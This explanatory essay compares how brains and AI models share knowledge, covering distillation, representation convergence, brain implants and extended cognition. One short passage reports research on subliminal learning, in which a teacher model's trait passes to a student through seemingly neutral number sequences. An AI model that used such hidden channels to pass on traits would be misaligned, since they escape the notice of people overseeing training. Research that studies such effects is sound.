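Hinton's analogy is a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing the content of every course. The analogy fits how developers train models better than how people use them. Copies of a chatbot talking to different users typically keep their weights fixed, so one copy doesn't learn from another's conversations unless the developer later trains the model on them.

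Averaging the weights of two models fails if the models didn't start out the same. Suppose that in one network, neuron 1 responds to dogs and neuron 2 responds to cars, while a second network has them the other way around. Both networks work well, but if an engineer averages their weights, each neuron in the combined network will respond weakly to both dogs and cars, and the combined network will be worse than either original.

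### Learning from another model's answers

A human teacher cannot transfer synapses to a student or average them with the student's. The teacher says or shows something, and the student's brain has to work out how to change its own synapses. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process." The closest equivalent for artificial networks is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The two models can differ in size and design because no weights are copied between them.

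The teacher's outputs say more than which answer is right. A network that classifies images gives each possible answer a score, zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature. Raising it spreads the probability more evenly, which makes the teacher's small preferences among wrong answers easier to learn from. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a picture of a BMW, which a network is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but much less likely to mistake for a carrot. The scores in this table are invented to show the effect:

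| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 77% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 17% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 6% |

A student that trains on the last column learns that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than like carrots, which it could not have learned from the label "BMW" alone.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the examples used for distillation. The smaller network answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected a single number that caused this, it recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had never seen one in training. It had learned which features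 make a digit look like a 3 from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a network's knowledge as the relationship it has learned between inputs and outputs, rather than any particular set of weights. By that definition, a brain and a machine could have the same knowledge in different formats, though the brain would still have to learn it.

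Distillation can also carry much more information than human teaching. Stellar Moments reports Hinton's example of a language model that gives a student model 32,000 probabilities, one for each possible next piece of text. A human teacher usually offers just one answer. Training a student model only on text that the teacher model has written is closer to a person learning from a book.

A model's outputs can also carry information that a reader would not notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The researchers called this subliminal learning. They found that it generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests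 that only a model with nearly the same weights could pick up the information in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up clusters of traits related to the teacher's.

### Fifty thousand years of talking

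In the 2025 interview, Hinton said that people are lucky to pass on ten bits per second, which is close to Zheng and Meister's estimate, while copies of a model share trillions. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. Passing on those bits at ten per second would take about 50,000 years. At 100 billion bits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center connection, it would take less than three minutes.

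The second connection is ten billion times faster. Hinton put the digital advantage at "billions" of times in the interview and "millions" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The advantage is enormous by either figure, but the calculation exaggerates how badly people do.

Not all of the information in a model's weights is factual knowledge. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would hold about two trillion bits of facts, which would take about 6,000 years to recite instead of 50,000.

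People also never need to pass on everything they know, because a sentence mostly refers to things the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" is about 20 characters, or 20 bits by Shannon's estimate, and it can change a driver's whole route because the driver already knows the roads. Ten thousand hours of instruction at ten bits per second comes to only 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes, yet that much training can be enough to make someone a competent surgeon. This calculation ignores practice, which teaches surgeons much of what they learn, but the instruction achieves a lot because students arrive with eyes, hands, language and years of schooling.

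Copies of a model also share a background, so a fairer comparison would count only what is new. Developers often add a skill to a model with a LoRA file of roughly 100 megabytes. Reciting that file at ten bits per second would take two and a half years, while sending it between machines would take a fraction of a second. The gap would remain even if people could send bits faster, because a listener could not install the file.

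### Separately trained models have private codes too

Hinton contrasts brains with copies of the same model. Two separately trained models are more like two brains. Each represents a text as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the two models' lists for the same sentence usually look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. Between models from different families, the average was between −0.03 and 0.04.

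Despite their differences, AI models may represent the world in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are imperfect versions of ideal forms. A photograph of a dog and the sentence "a dog is running" both come from the same world, so a model that gets good enough at handling either images or text should learn that dogs are closer to wolves than to cars. The researchers found that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar.

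A test of this idea used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the test compared the ten other pictures that a vision model placed closest to it with the ten captions that a language model placed closest to its caption. The score was the share of these neighbors that matched.

If two codes really have the same structure, it might be possible to translate between them without a dictionary. Hyperalignment, the method for matching brains, needs both people to watch the same film. Jha and colleagues built a translator for text embeddings, called vec2vec, that never sees the same text in both codes. It converts each model's embeddings into a shared code and back out again, and its training combines four goals:

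- A second network tries to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding that goes into the shared code and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- An embedding translated from model A to model B and back to A should also return to where it started.
- Texts that are close together before translation should be close together afterward.

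They trained it on a million texts from each model, with no overlap between the two sets. To test it, they translated embeddings and checked whether each result was closer to its correct target than to any of 8,191 others. This was true 82 to 100 percent of the time between models from different families.

This is impressive evidence for shared structure, but the models were already similar, since they all learned from written text with similar training goals. On medical records, accuracy between families ranged from 1 to 60 percent, and it was often near zero when one of the models was CLIP, which had also learned from images. Training was unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Training also needed a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was still 81 percent with 50,000 texts from one of the models, but it fell to 1 percent with 10,000.

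Like the mappings between brains, vec2vec translates only a model's current representations, not its stored knowledge. It can convey to model B roughly which text model A has just processed, and the researchers used it to recover details from private emails.

### How much do the models really agree?

Several groups tested the Platonic hypothesis in 2026 and found less agreement than the original results suggested. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Their embeddings have more numbers, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. The study corrected for this by shuffling the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, measuring the similarity again, and counting only what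 exceeded the shuffled score. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the neighbor test for using a collection of only 1,024 pictures. If the collection contains only a few cars, they will be a car's neighbors in both models because nothing else is closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbor might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbors that matched fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. The models still agreed on broad categories, but better language models and more detailed captions didn't produce agreement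 on the finer points.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of the hypothesis. The study took the shortest network of links that would connect every item in a collection, and found that more capable models agreed more about which items were directly linked. So some large-scale structure seems to converge. But agreement weakened the more closely the lengths of the links had to match.

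The studies disagree about whether the common structure is local or global, but none finds that exact distances match well. This limits translation by rotation, the mapping hyperalignment uses, because a rotation preserves distances and so cannot fully match two codes whose distances differ. A more flexible program such as vec2vec might do better, but it has to learn the distortions from data.

Networks can have similar structures without using the same coordinates. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on artificial languages that shared abstract rules but had different words and low-level grammar. Networks trained on different languages still developed similar structures, mainly in their middle layers. A network that learned two languages represented them in shared coordinates only if its training data included enough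 sentences that mixed the two. Without shared coordinates, a program fitted to read the network's representations of one language must be refitted to read those of the other.

Mathematicians have not settled when models should converge on the same representation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that certain models will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if they train on matching views of the same world. A reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), objects that in the idealized case, where each view reveals the world's full state, so many solutions are equally good that two models could both be optimal and learn representations with nothing in common. With 60 possible states and eight numbers per embedding, the best solutions can differ in 436 independent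 ways, and rotation accounts for only 28 of them.

### Could a model be a common language for brains?

A shared code would be useful for connecting many brains. Translating directly between every pair of people in a group of 100 would take 4,950 mappings, but translating between each person and a common code would take only 100. A language model would be a good choice for that code because it covers most subjects that people write about.

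Researchers can test part of this idea by using a language model to predict brain activity. They give the same story to the model and to a person in an fMRI scanner, then fit a formula that predicts activity in each part of the brain from the numbers inside the model. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), for example, fitted the formula for 416 brain regions on eight sections of the recording and tested it on a ninth.

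The result most relevant to a common language comes from *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025), which used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. A formula fitted to speakers of one language also predicted the average brain activity of people who had heard the story in another. The words and sounds differed, so much of what the formula captured was presumably meaning.

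Other studies support this. *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025) reports that a model's embeddings of paraphrases also predict the brain's response to the original sentence, and that using more paraphrases improves the prediction. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) links the match between model and brain to areas that respond consistently to a concept whether it is shown in words or pictures.

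But a model can predict brain activity well for uninteresting reasons. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language model predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in one set of brain responses to sentences. In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues reexamined this kind of result and found that some earlier tests had mixed the moments used to fit the formula with those used to test it. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighboring moments look alike. A feature that recorded only how close together two moments were predicted brain activity better than the language model did.

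Even with sound methods, it is hard to tell what the match between a language model and the brain consists of. Lepori and Kay (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, found that the most general features in a model explained brain responses best, which suggests a real correspondence. But they could explain activity in the frontal language areas fairly well just from how surprising each word was. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) notes that a successful prediction shows that the model contains information relevant to the brain, but not which parts of the model carry it.

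So a language model could plausibly serve as a rough common code for reading what people are hearing or thinking about. Decoders that recover the gist of a story from fMRI already use a language model. But the evidence is strongest for general meaning, which people can already put into words. To improve on a text message, the common code would have to carry what words leave out, such as exactly how an experienced doctor recognizes a rare disease. The 2026 studies found that even AI models differ in fine detail, and nobody has shown that a model's code captures what is particular to one person's knowledge. Sharing that knowledge would also require a way to write it into the second brain.

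| | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two separately trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal code | Different, with some shared structure | Identical | Different, with some shared structure |
| Copying stored knowledge directly | Not possible today | Takes minutes | Does not work, except by replacing one model with the other |
| Averaging what each has learned | Not possible | Routine during training | Usually ruins both |
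| Learning from the other's outputs | Speech, writing and demonstration, at roughly 10 bits per second | Possible, but copying is easier | Distillation |
| Translating current activity | Rough, after both have seen the same material | Unnecessary | Good for some text models, even without shared examples |

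## How could a person use a shared external knowledge store?

People already consult shared knowledge stores by typing or speaking a question and reading or hearing the answer. A brain implant can now send the question, but the answer still has to come through the eyes or ears. Animal experiments suggest that a person could learn to understand simple messages delivered to the brain by electrodes. Nobody has written a fact into a person's memory or built a computer that works as an extra piece of cortex.

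### From the World Brain to language models

In the late 1930s, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain," a permanent encyclopedia that specialists would keep up to date and anyone could consult. He expected it to use microfilm, with full copies in libraries on several continents so that no single disaster could destroy it. A student anywhere could project a page onto a screen.

Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, was interested in how people find things. His 1945 essay "As We May Think" describes the memex, a desk that would hold its owner's books and letters on microfilm. An index makes a reader work down through categories, but human memory jumps from one item to a related one. The memex would therefore let its owner link any two items permanently and build chains of links, called trails. In Bush's example, the owner collects articles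 on why the Turkish short bow did better than the English longbow in the Crusades, joins them into a trail, and years later gives a copy to a friend. Bush also wondered whether a machine could exchange electrical signals with the nerves instead of going through the fingers and eyes.

The web combined a store that anyone can reach with links between its pages, but readers still have to find the right pages and piece together what they need. An AI model is also a shared store, since all its users query the same weights, and it does much of that work for them by generating an answer to their particular question. However, its false answers can be as fluent as its true ones, and users have no page to check unless the model also searches for documents and cites them.

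### Looking up a fact and having it in mind

Suppose a doctor is considering clarithromycin, a common antibiotic, for a patient who has a chest infection and takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Clarithromycin blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin can build up to several times its usual level in the blood and damage the patient's muscles.

A doctor can get the right answer from a database or an AI model in seconds, but only if they suspect a problem and ask. Prescribing software gets around this by checking every prescription automatically, but it raises so many unhelpful alarms that doctors learn to dismiss them. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of such systems and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts.

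Suppose another patient on simvastatin comes in with sore thighs and dark urine, but doesn't mention the clarithromycin that a different clinic prescribed last week. No alert appears, because the doctor isn't writing a prescription. But a doctor who knows about the interaction may think of it on hearing the symptoms, without looking anything up, and ask about recent antibiotics.

An AI model that listened to the consultation through a microphone could suggest the same question, with no implant. It would have to make suggestions rarely enough that the doctor kept paying attention to them. The model would also have found the connection itself, and the doctor would only be following its advice.

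The table lists four ways to connect a brain to a store, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Design | Signal from the brain | What comes back | Format of the answer | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query by thought | Attempted or imagined words | Text, speech or a finished task | Ordinary language | A prototype with one participant |
| Artificial sense | A query, or nothing | Patterns of stimulation | A code that the user learns | Simple quantities, such as the direction of a target, in monkeys |
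| Written memory | A query, plus recordings that show how this brain represents things | Lasting changes to synapses | The user's own neural code | Simple associations in mice |
| External cortex | Continuous activity from large areas | Continuous stimulation | A code that brain and machine develop together | Artificial links between two sites in a monkey's cortex |

### Asking by thought

In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man in the company's speech trial and built eight features there, including an AI agent triggered by thought. Tesla Mag reports that the man imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an agent based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer. The agent does this by taking control of the operating system, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером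 силой мысли* (2026). Another new feature detects when he is trying to speak, so he no longer needs a button to start and stop the decoder.

Chip.pl reports that Neuralink has tested these features with only one participant and has published no figures for their speed, accuracy or reliability. Even if they are slow, they could be very useful to a man who can't move or speak, because he can set off a long series of clicks with one sentence. As in its other speech work, the implant turns neural activity into words. Grok would act on those words in the same way if they came from a keyboard.

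A healthy doctor would gain much less. Neuralink's best speech result is 75 words per minute, so a 15-word question would take 12 seconds, about twice as long as saying it aloud. The doctor could ask silently and keep both hands free, but even that may not require surgery. In 2018, Kapur and colleagues at MIT built a headset that picks up faint electrical signals in the jaw and face when people silently say words. It recognized about 92 percent of words correctly from a small vocabulary and played its answers through the bones of the skull.

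A device that decodes inner speech also needs a way to tell a request from a passing thought. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes the Stanford decoder for imagined sentences, tested with three people with ALS and one who had had a brain stem stroke. To keep it from transmitting private thoughts, the researchers tried a password. The decoder stayed off until the person imagined saying "chitty chitty bang bang," which it recognized more than 98 percent of the time. "Hey Neuralink" presumably has a similar purpose.

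The more the AI contributes, the harder it is to tell what the user meant to say. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has used Grok to suggest replies in conversation and to draft some of his posts on X, so his readers can't easily tell which words he chose. In t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*, the neurologist Eran Klein calls this use of AI a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

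Querying the store by thought would help with the first patient if the doctor suspected an interaction, but not with the second, because the doctor would have no reason to ask.

### Learning to read a new signal

An implant could instead deliver the answer as a pattern of stimulation that means nothing to the user at first. With practice, the user would learn to read it. Engineers would then not need to know how the brain represents the content.

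People can learn new codes of this kind through the skin. *From computers to cultivation* cites devices that let blind people explore their surroundings through sound or touch. In 1969, Bach-y-Rita and colleagues described an early one that turned a camera image into vibrations at 400 points on the user's back. Blind users learned to recognize objects with it. In 2019, Reed and colleagues gave each of the 39 speech sounds of English its own pattern of vibration on the forearm. After one to four hours of training, people identified about 86 percent of the sounds.

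Animals can learn to use a new kind of signal delivered through electrodes in the brain. In 2013, Thomson and colleagues fitted rats with an infrared detector that stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. At first, the rats reacted as though something had touched their faces. After about a month, they used the signal to find sources of infrared light, which rats can't normally see.

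In 2015, Dadarlat and colleagues stimulated a monkey's cortex in a pattern that depended on the direction and distance from its hand to a hidden target. Early in training, the monkey also saw a visual cue with the same information. It learned to reach the target using only the stimulation. When it had both signals, it combined them and was more accurate than with either one alone, as people are when they can both see and feel an object.

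These signals gave the animals information about one or two quantities. Conveying a fact about two drugs would require something more like a language, spelled out in letters or speech sounds, and a sighted doctor could almost certainly read the words faster on a screen. An artificial sense looks more useful for tracking a quantity while doing something else. Anesthetists already have one in the blood oxygen monitor, which beeps with each of the patient's heartbeats. The pitch falls when the oxygen level does, so they can notice a drop without looking up.

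A similar signal could grow stronger as a database calculated a higher probability that a patient's symptoms came from a drug reaction. That might help with the second patient, because the doctor wouldn't have to ask for it. But the doctor would feel only that something was wrong and would then have to find out what, and a tone in an earpiece could give the same warning.

### Writing the answer into memory

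If a device could change the right synapses, the doctor would simply know about the interaction. But each brain stores concepts in its own format, so the device would have to work out which synapses hold the relevant concepts in this doctor's brain.

In *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a proposal for connecting brains to the internet, Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019) look forward to "practically instantaneous and nearly perfect learning." As evidence that this is possible in principle, they cite a 2011 brain-scanning experiment by Shibata and colleagues. Participants first looked at striped patterns tilted in three directions, and the researchers trained a decoder to tell from activity in their visual cortex which tilt they were seeing. Over the following days, the participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a disk on a screen grow by somehow controlling their brain activity, without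 knowing that it grew when their activity resembled the pattern for one particular tilt. Afterward, they were better at recognizing that tilt.

The result is striking but a poor example of instant learning. The training took five to ten days, and the participants' own brains produced the patterns while the machine only scored them. The participants became slightly better at recognizing one angle.

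A fact is much harder to write because it is useful only if the right things bring it to mind. The doctor should think of the interaction when reading either drug's name or hearing about sore thighs. A doctor who learned about the interaction in a pharmacology course also knows that it happens because the antibiotic blocks the liver enzyme. That doctor can work out that another antibiotic that blocks the enzyme would be dangerous too, and that one that doesn't is probably safer. Martins and colleagues concede that injecting facts may not produce understanding. They think manual skills, such as playing the piano, might be easier to inject. That seems optimistic, because a pianist's skill is specific to that pianist's body and motor cortex.

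Writing facts into people's memories would also give up much of what makes a shared store useful. When advice about a drug changes, an editor can correct a database once, and every doctor who consults it afterward gets the new version. If 10,000 doctors had the old advice in their synapses, a device would have to find and change it in each of them, along with any conclusions they had drawn from it. Doctors can also check where a database entry came from, while an implanted memory might feel like something they had always known.

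### An external cortex

An external cortex would continuously receive the brain's activity, process it and send activity back, without the person having to ask a question. When the second patient described the sore thighs, the doctor's neural response would pass to the machine, and the idea of asking about antibiotics would come to mind as if the doctor had thought of it unaided.

The best evidence that a brain can adopt an artificial connection is an experiment by Jackson, Mavoori and Fetz in 2006. They gave monkeys a small battery-powered chip that detected spikes at one site in the motor cortex and stimulated a second site immediately after each one. After a day or more, stimulating the first site produced movements more like those produced by stimulating the second. The change lasted for more than a week after the researchers switched off the connection. The hippocampal memory prosthesis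 also records at one site and stimulates another, but both devices connect two parts of the same brain, and neither gives the brain knowledge it lacked.

The machine would also need to be close by to take part in the fast exchanges between neurons. Whether a synapse gets stronger or weaker can depend on which of its two neurons fires first, often by no more than about 20 milliseconds. Martins and colleagues put the round trip for data between New York and London at about 90 milliseconds. A data center across the ocean would be fast enough for answering questions, since people often need half a second or more to remember something, but too slow for these exchanges. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so the round trip to a computer 1,000 kilometers away would take about 10 milliseconds, plus computing time.

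### A robot at every synapse

Martins and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for such a system. They conclude that present-day interfaces, even in improved forms, can't be scaled up to do the job, and they propose three kinds of microscopic robot instead. The robots would enter through the bloodstream and cross into the brain:

- An endoneurobot would sit inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, near the point where spikes begin.
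- A gliabot would sit inside each of roughly 85 billion glial cells, which support the neurons, and help to pass on data.
- A synaptobot, the smallest, would sit beside each of about 242 trillion synapses. A trillion carrier robots would deliver them, 24 at a time, in about ten trips each.

The synaptobots would take up as much as 9 percent of the brain's volume, just under the 10 percent that the paper treats as the safe limit. They would detect an estimated 4.3 × 10^15 spikes per second and send the data, a total of 5.5 × 10^16 bits per second, through a network of optical fibers inside the head.

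Carrying that much data across the Atlantic for one person would take about 345 cables of the kind the paper mentions. But this estimate counts each spike about 2,800 times, once for each of a typical neuron's synapses. Recording each spike only once would reduce the data rate to about 20 trillion bits per second, which one cable could carry. So the volume of data may not be the worst problem.

Heat looks like a more serious problem. The paper suggests giving each synaptobot a processor that performs about 100 million operations per second. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit, known as the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. If each operation erased a single bit, 242 trillion robots running at full speed would give off at least 72 watts, while the whole brain runs on 15 to 25 watts. The paper also considers a smaller fleet in which each robot monitors ten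 synapses, which would still add at least 7 watts. Real chips use many millions of times more energy per operation than the Landauer limit. The robots could stay idle most of the time, and some designs could in theory get below the limit, but nobody has built a processor remotely like that.

No one has built the robots either. They would be made of diamond-like material that a "nanofactory" would assemble atom by atom, and no such factory exists. In 2019, the paper called it conceivable that the technology would arrive within 20 to 30 years. It describes the robots' sensors and routes through the brain in detail but says much less about what the robots should write to the brain to give a person a particular piece of knowledge.

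### Kurzweil's neocortex in the cloud

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* opens with a quotation from Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted something similar for years. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he expected blood-cell-sized computers to enter the brain in the 2030s and provide "gateways to the cloud." He explains why he thinks this matters in a 2018 interview reprinted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*. About two million years ago, human ancestors evolved more neocortex, which made abstract thought, language and technology possible, but the skull couldn't keep growing because birth would have become impossible. A synthetic neocortex in the cloud would have no such limit, so the non-biological part of a person's thinking could keep expanding.

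Kurzweil said in that interview that this would multiply human intelligence a billion-fold by 2045. By his 2024 TED talk, he had lowered that figure to a million-fold, according to NAB Amplify.

Ray Kurzweil's record on computing gives his forecast some weight. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalls predicting in 1999 that a computer would be able to do anything a human can by 2029, when most experts at a Stanford conference expected it to take about a century. That date no longer looks too early. But he based it on how much computation a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for more than 80 years. The number of neurons that researchers can record with electrodes has also grown exponentially, but takes at least five years to double. Reaching even 1 percent of the neurons in the cortex from Neuralink's 1,024 channels would take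 about 17 doublings, or roughly 90 years at that pace.

A new technology could break this trend, and Kurzweil's forecast depends on one doing so. In September 2026, he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to send magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and use them to read and stimulate neurons. The company has raised $27 million and done some experiments on mice, Oreskovic reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). The headset it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Neuralink has a more modest aim for healthy people and hopes to implant its device in one by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025).

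People are very unlikely to have a cloud neocortex in the early 2030s, and there is little reason to expect one by 2039 unless AI greatly speeds up the research. Kurzweil seems to be counting on that. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as quoted by Publishers Weekly, says that people will build these interfaces around 2045 "aided by superhuman AI."

### What relying on a store does to memory

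People who expect to be able to look something up again tend to remember less of it. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements remembered fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, the computer saved the statements in named folders, and people were better at remembering the folder than the statement.

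The study became famous as evidence of "digital amnesia," but one of its four experiments later failed to replicate. In that experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to indicate the color of words on a screen. After hard questions, they responded more slowly to words such as "Google," apparently because they were already thinking about searching. When Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, they found no significant effect. Betsy Sparrow objected that Camerer's team had shown the same words several times and had made people hold a number in memory for a whole block of words rather than for one word at a time.

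*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* (Hesselmann, 2020) fixed both problems and replaced outdated words such as "Altavista." After hard questions, the 89 people in the analysis took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 milliseconds to respond to other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

These failures concern whether hard questions make people think of the internet. The finding that people forget what they have saved has held up better, with some qualifications. In 2021, Schooler and Storm reproduced it only when participants had reason to trust that the computer would save their work. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* found a similar effect on memory in a task where people copied patterns. Those who looked back at the original more often, instead of holding it in mind, finished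 faster and remembered less. Results were more mixed when people knew a memory test was coming.

Forgetting saved information can be sensible if it helps a person remember something else. In a 2015 study by Storm and Stone, people who studied two lists of words remembered the second better if they had been able to save the first. People also choose fairly well what to save. In four experiments reported in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants saved the word pairs they found hardest.

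AI models can take over reasoning as well as remembering, so the losses may be larger. *Outsourcing cognition* distinguishes tools that support thinking, such as reminders, from tools that replace it. Experiments from 2025 suggest this distinction matters. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students AI help while they practiced math. Those with an ordinary chatbot got 48 percent more practice problems right than students without one, but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers avoided most of this harm.

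Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The difference is less surprising because ChatGPT had written many of its users' sentences.

The most relevant evidence for the doctor comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths during the examination. After the system arrived, doctors working without it found at least one precancerous growth in 22 percent of examinations, down from 28 percent before. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop. But if the AI caused it, a few months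 of help weakened a skill that experienced doctors had practiced for years.

A doctor who stops learning drug interactions because the database has them will do just as well with the first patient but worse with the second. The loss may be smaller for experts, since *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that people who know more are less affected by relying on the internet.

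### When stored information counts as belief

In the 2018 interview, Kurzweil said that phones already extend the brain, and he called their being outside the body "an arbitrary distinction." Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued more carefully for a similar view in 1998, using an example that *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* retells. Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a poor memory, so he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

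Clark and Chalmers did not think that every written fact counts as a belief. Otto's notebook is always at hand, easy to consult and trusted, and it holds information that he consciously accepted in the past and wrote down for that reason.

A doctor's phone with a good drug database could easily be close at hand and quick to consult. A careful doctor might not accept every entry automatically, and should be slower still to accept an AI model's answers. A shared store would mostly fail the condition that the person accepted the information in the past, because other people wrote it and the doctor has never seen most of it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require that condition, since something like memory tampering could presumably give a person a belief they had never considered. But without it, a doctor who trusted the database would count as believing thousands of facts about drugs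 they had never heard of, which seems absurd.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument even for Otto. They argue that being connected to a thinking system doesn't make something part of it, just as a pencil that helps a mathematician think doesn't do any thinking itself. They also argue that thought involves representations with meaning of their own, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people agree on how to read it. Human memory also has quirks that a notebook lacks, such as a tendency to retain the beginning and end of a list best.

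Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think any more than a pencil does, so a part can belong to a thinking system without thinking by itself. As for the quirks, an alien whose memory worked very differently from ours could still remember things. *Embodying Bounded Rationality* calls this position extended functionalism, in which a notebook and a group of neurons can be equivalent if both support memory. Others accept that external tools matter a great deal but deny that they are literally parts of the mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls this view embedded cognition, and it is enough to explain everything Otto does.

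AI models make the dispute harder to settle because they do more than hold information. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new term for generative AI intervening in the process of writing or drawing, and considers whether this could lead to alienation and a loss of creative ability. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that an AI's response may lead a student to reframe the problem or ask a new question, so the AI can shape the student's thinking while it is in progress.

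Clark discussed the subject in "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025). He told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading," and that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail. People who relied on a shared store would be similarly vulnerable to whoever runs it.

*Extended Cognition and the Internet* also quotes Clark as writing that the brain "remains the core and currently the most active element" of an extended mind. That is plainly true of Otto and his notebook, but much less clearly true of the man who imagines one sentence while Grok plans and carries out the rest of the task. He may be working with a separate system that does its own reasoning, as a manager works with an assistant, and few people would say that the assistant's reasoning is the manager's.

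An external cortex might satisfy both sides. Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could in principle extend beyond the skull, and deny only that it does so with notebooks and similar tools. If a machine constantly exchanged signals with the cortex, and its internal states had meaning as neural activity does, they would have little reason to exclude it from the mind.

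## Could brains be linked into a larger mind?

So far, researchers have linked brains only well enough to pass simple choices between them, usually one bit at a time. The two halves of a human brain are linked far more richly, by some 200 million nerve fibers, so a mind can evidently depend on two large pieces of tissue working together. No implant comes close to that many connections, and people already get many of the benefits of a link by talking to each other.

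### Letting neurons do the translating

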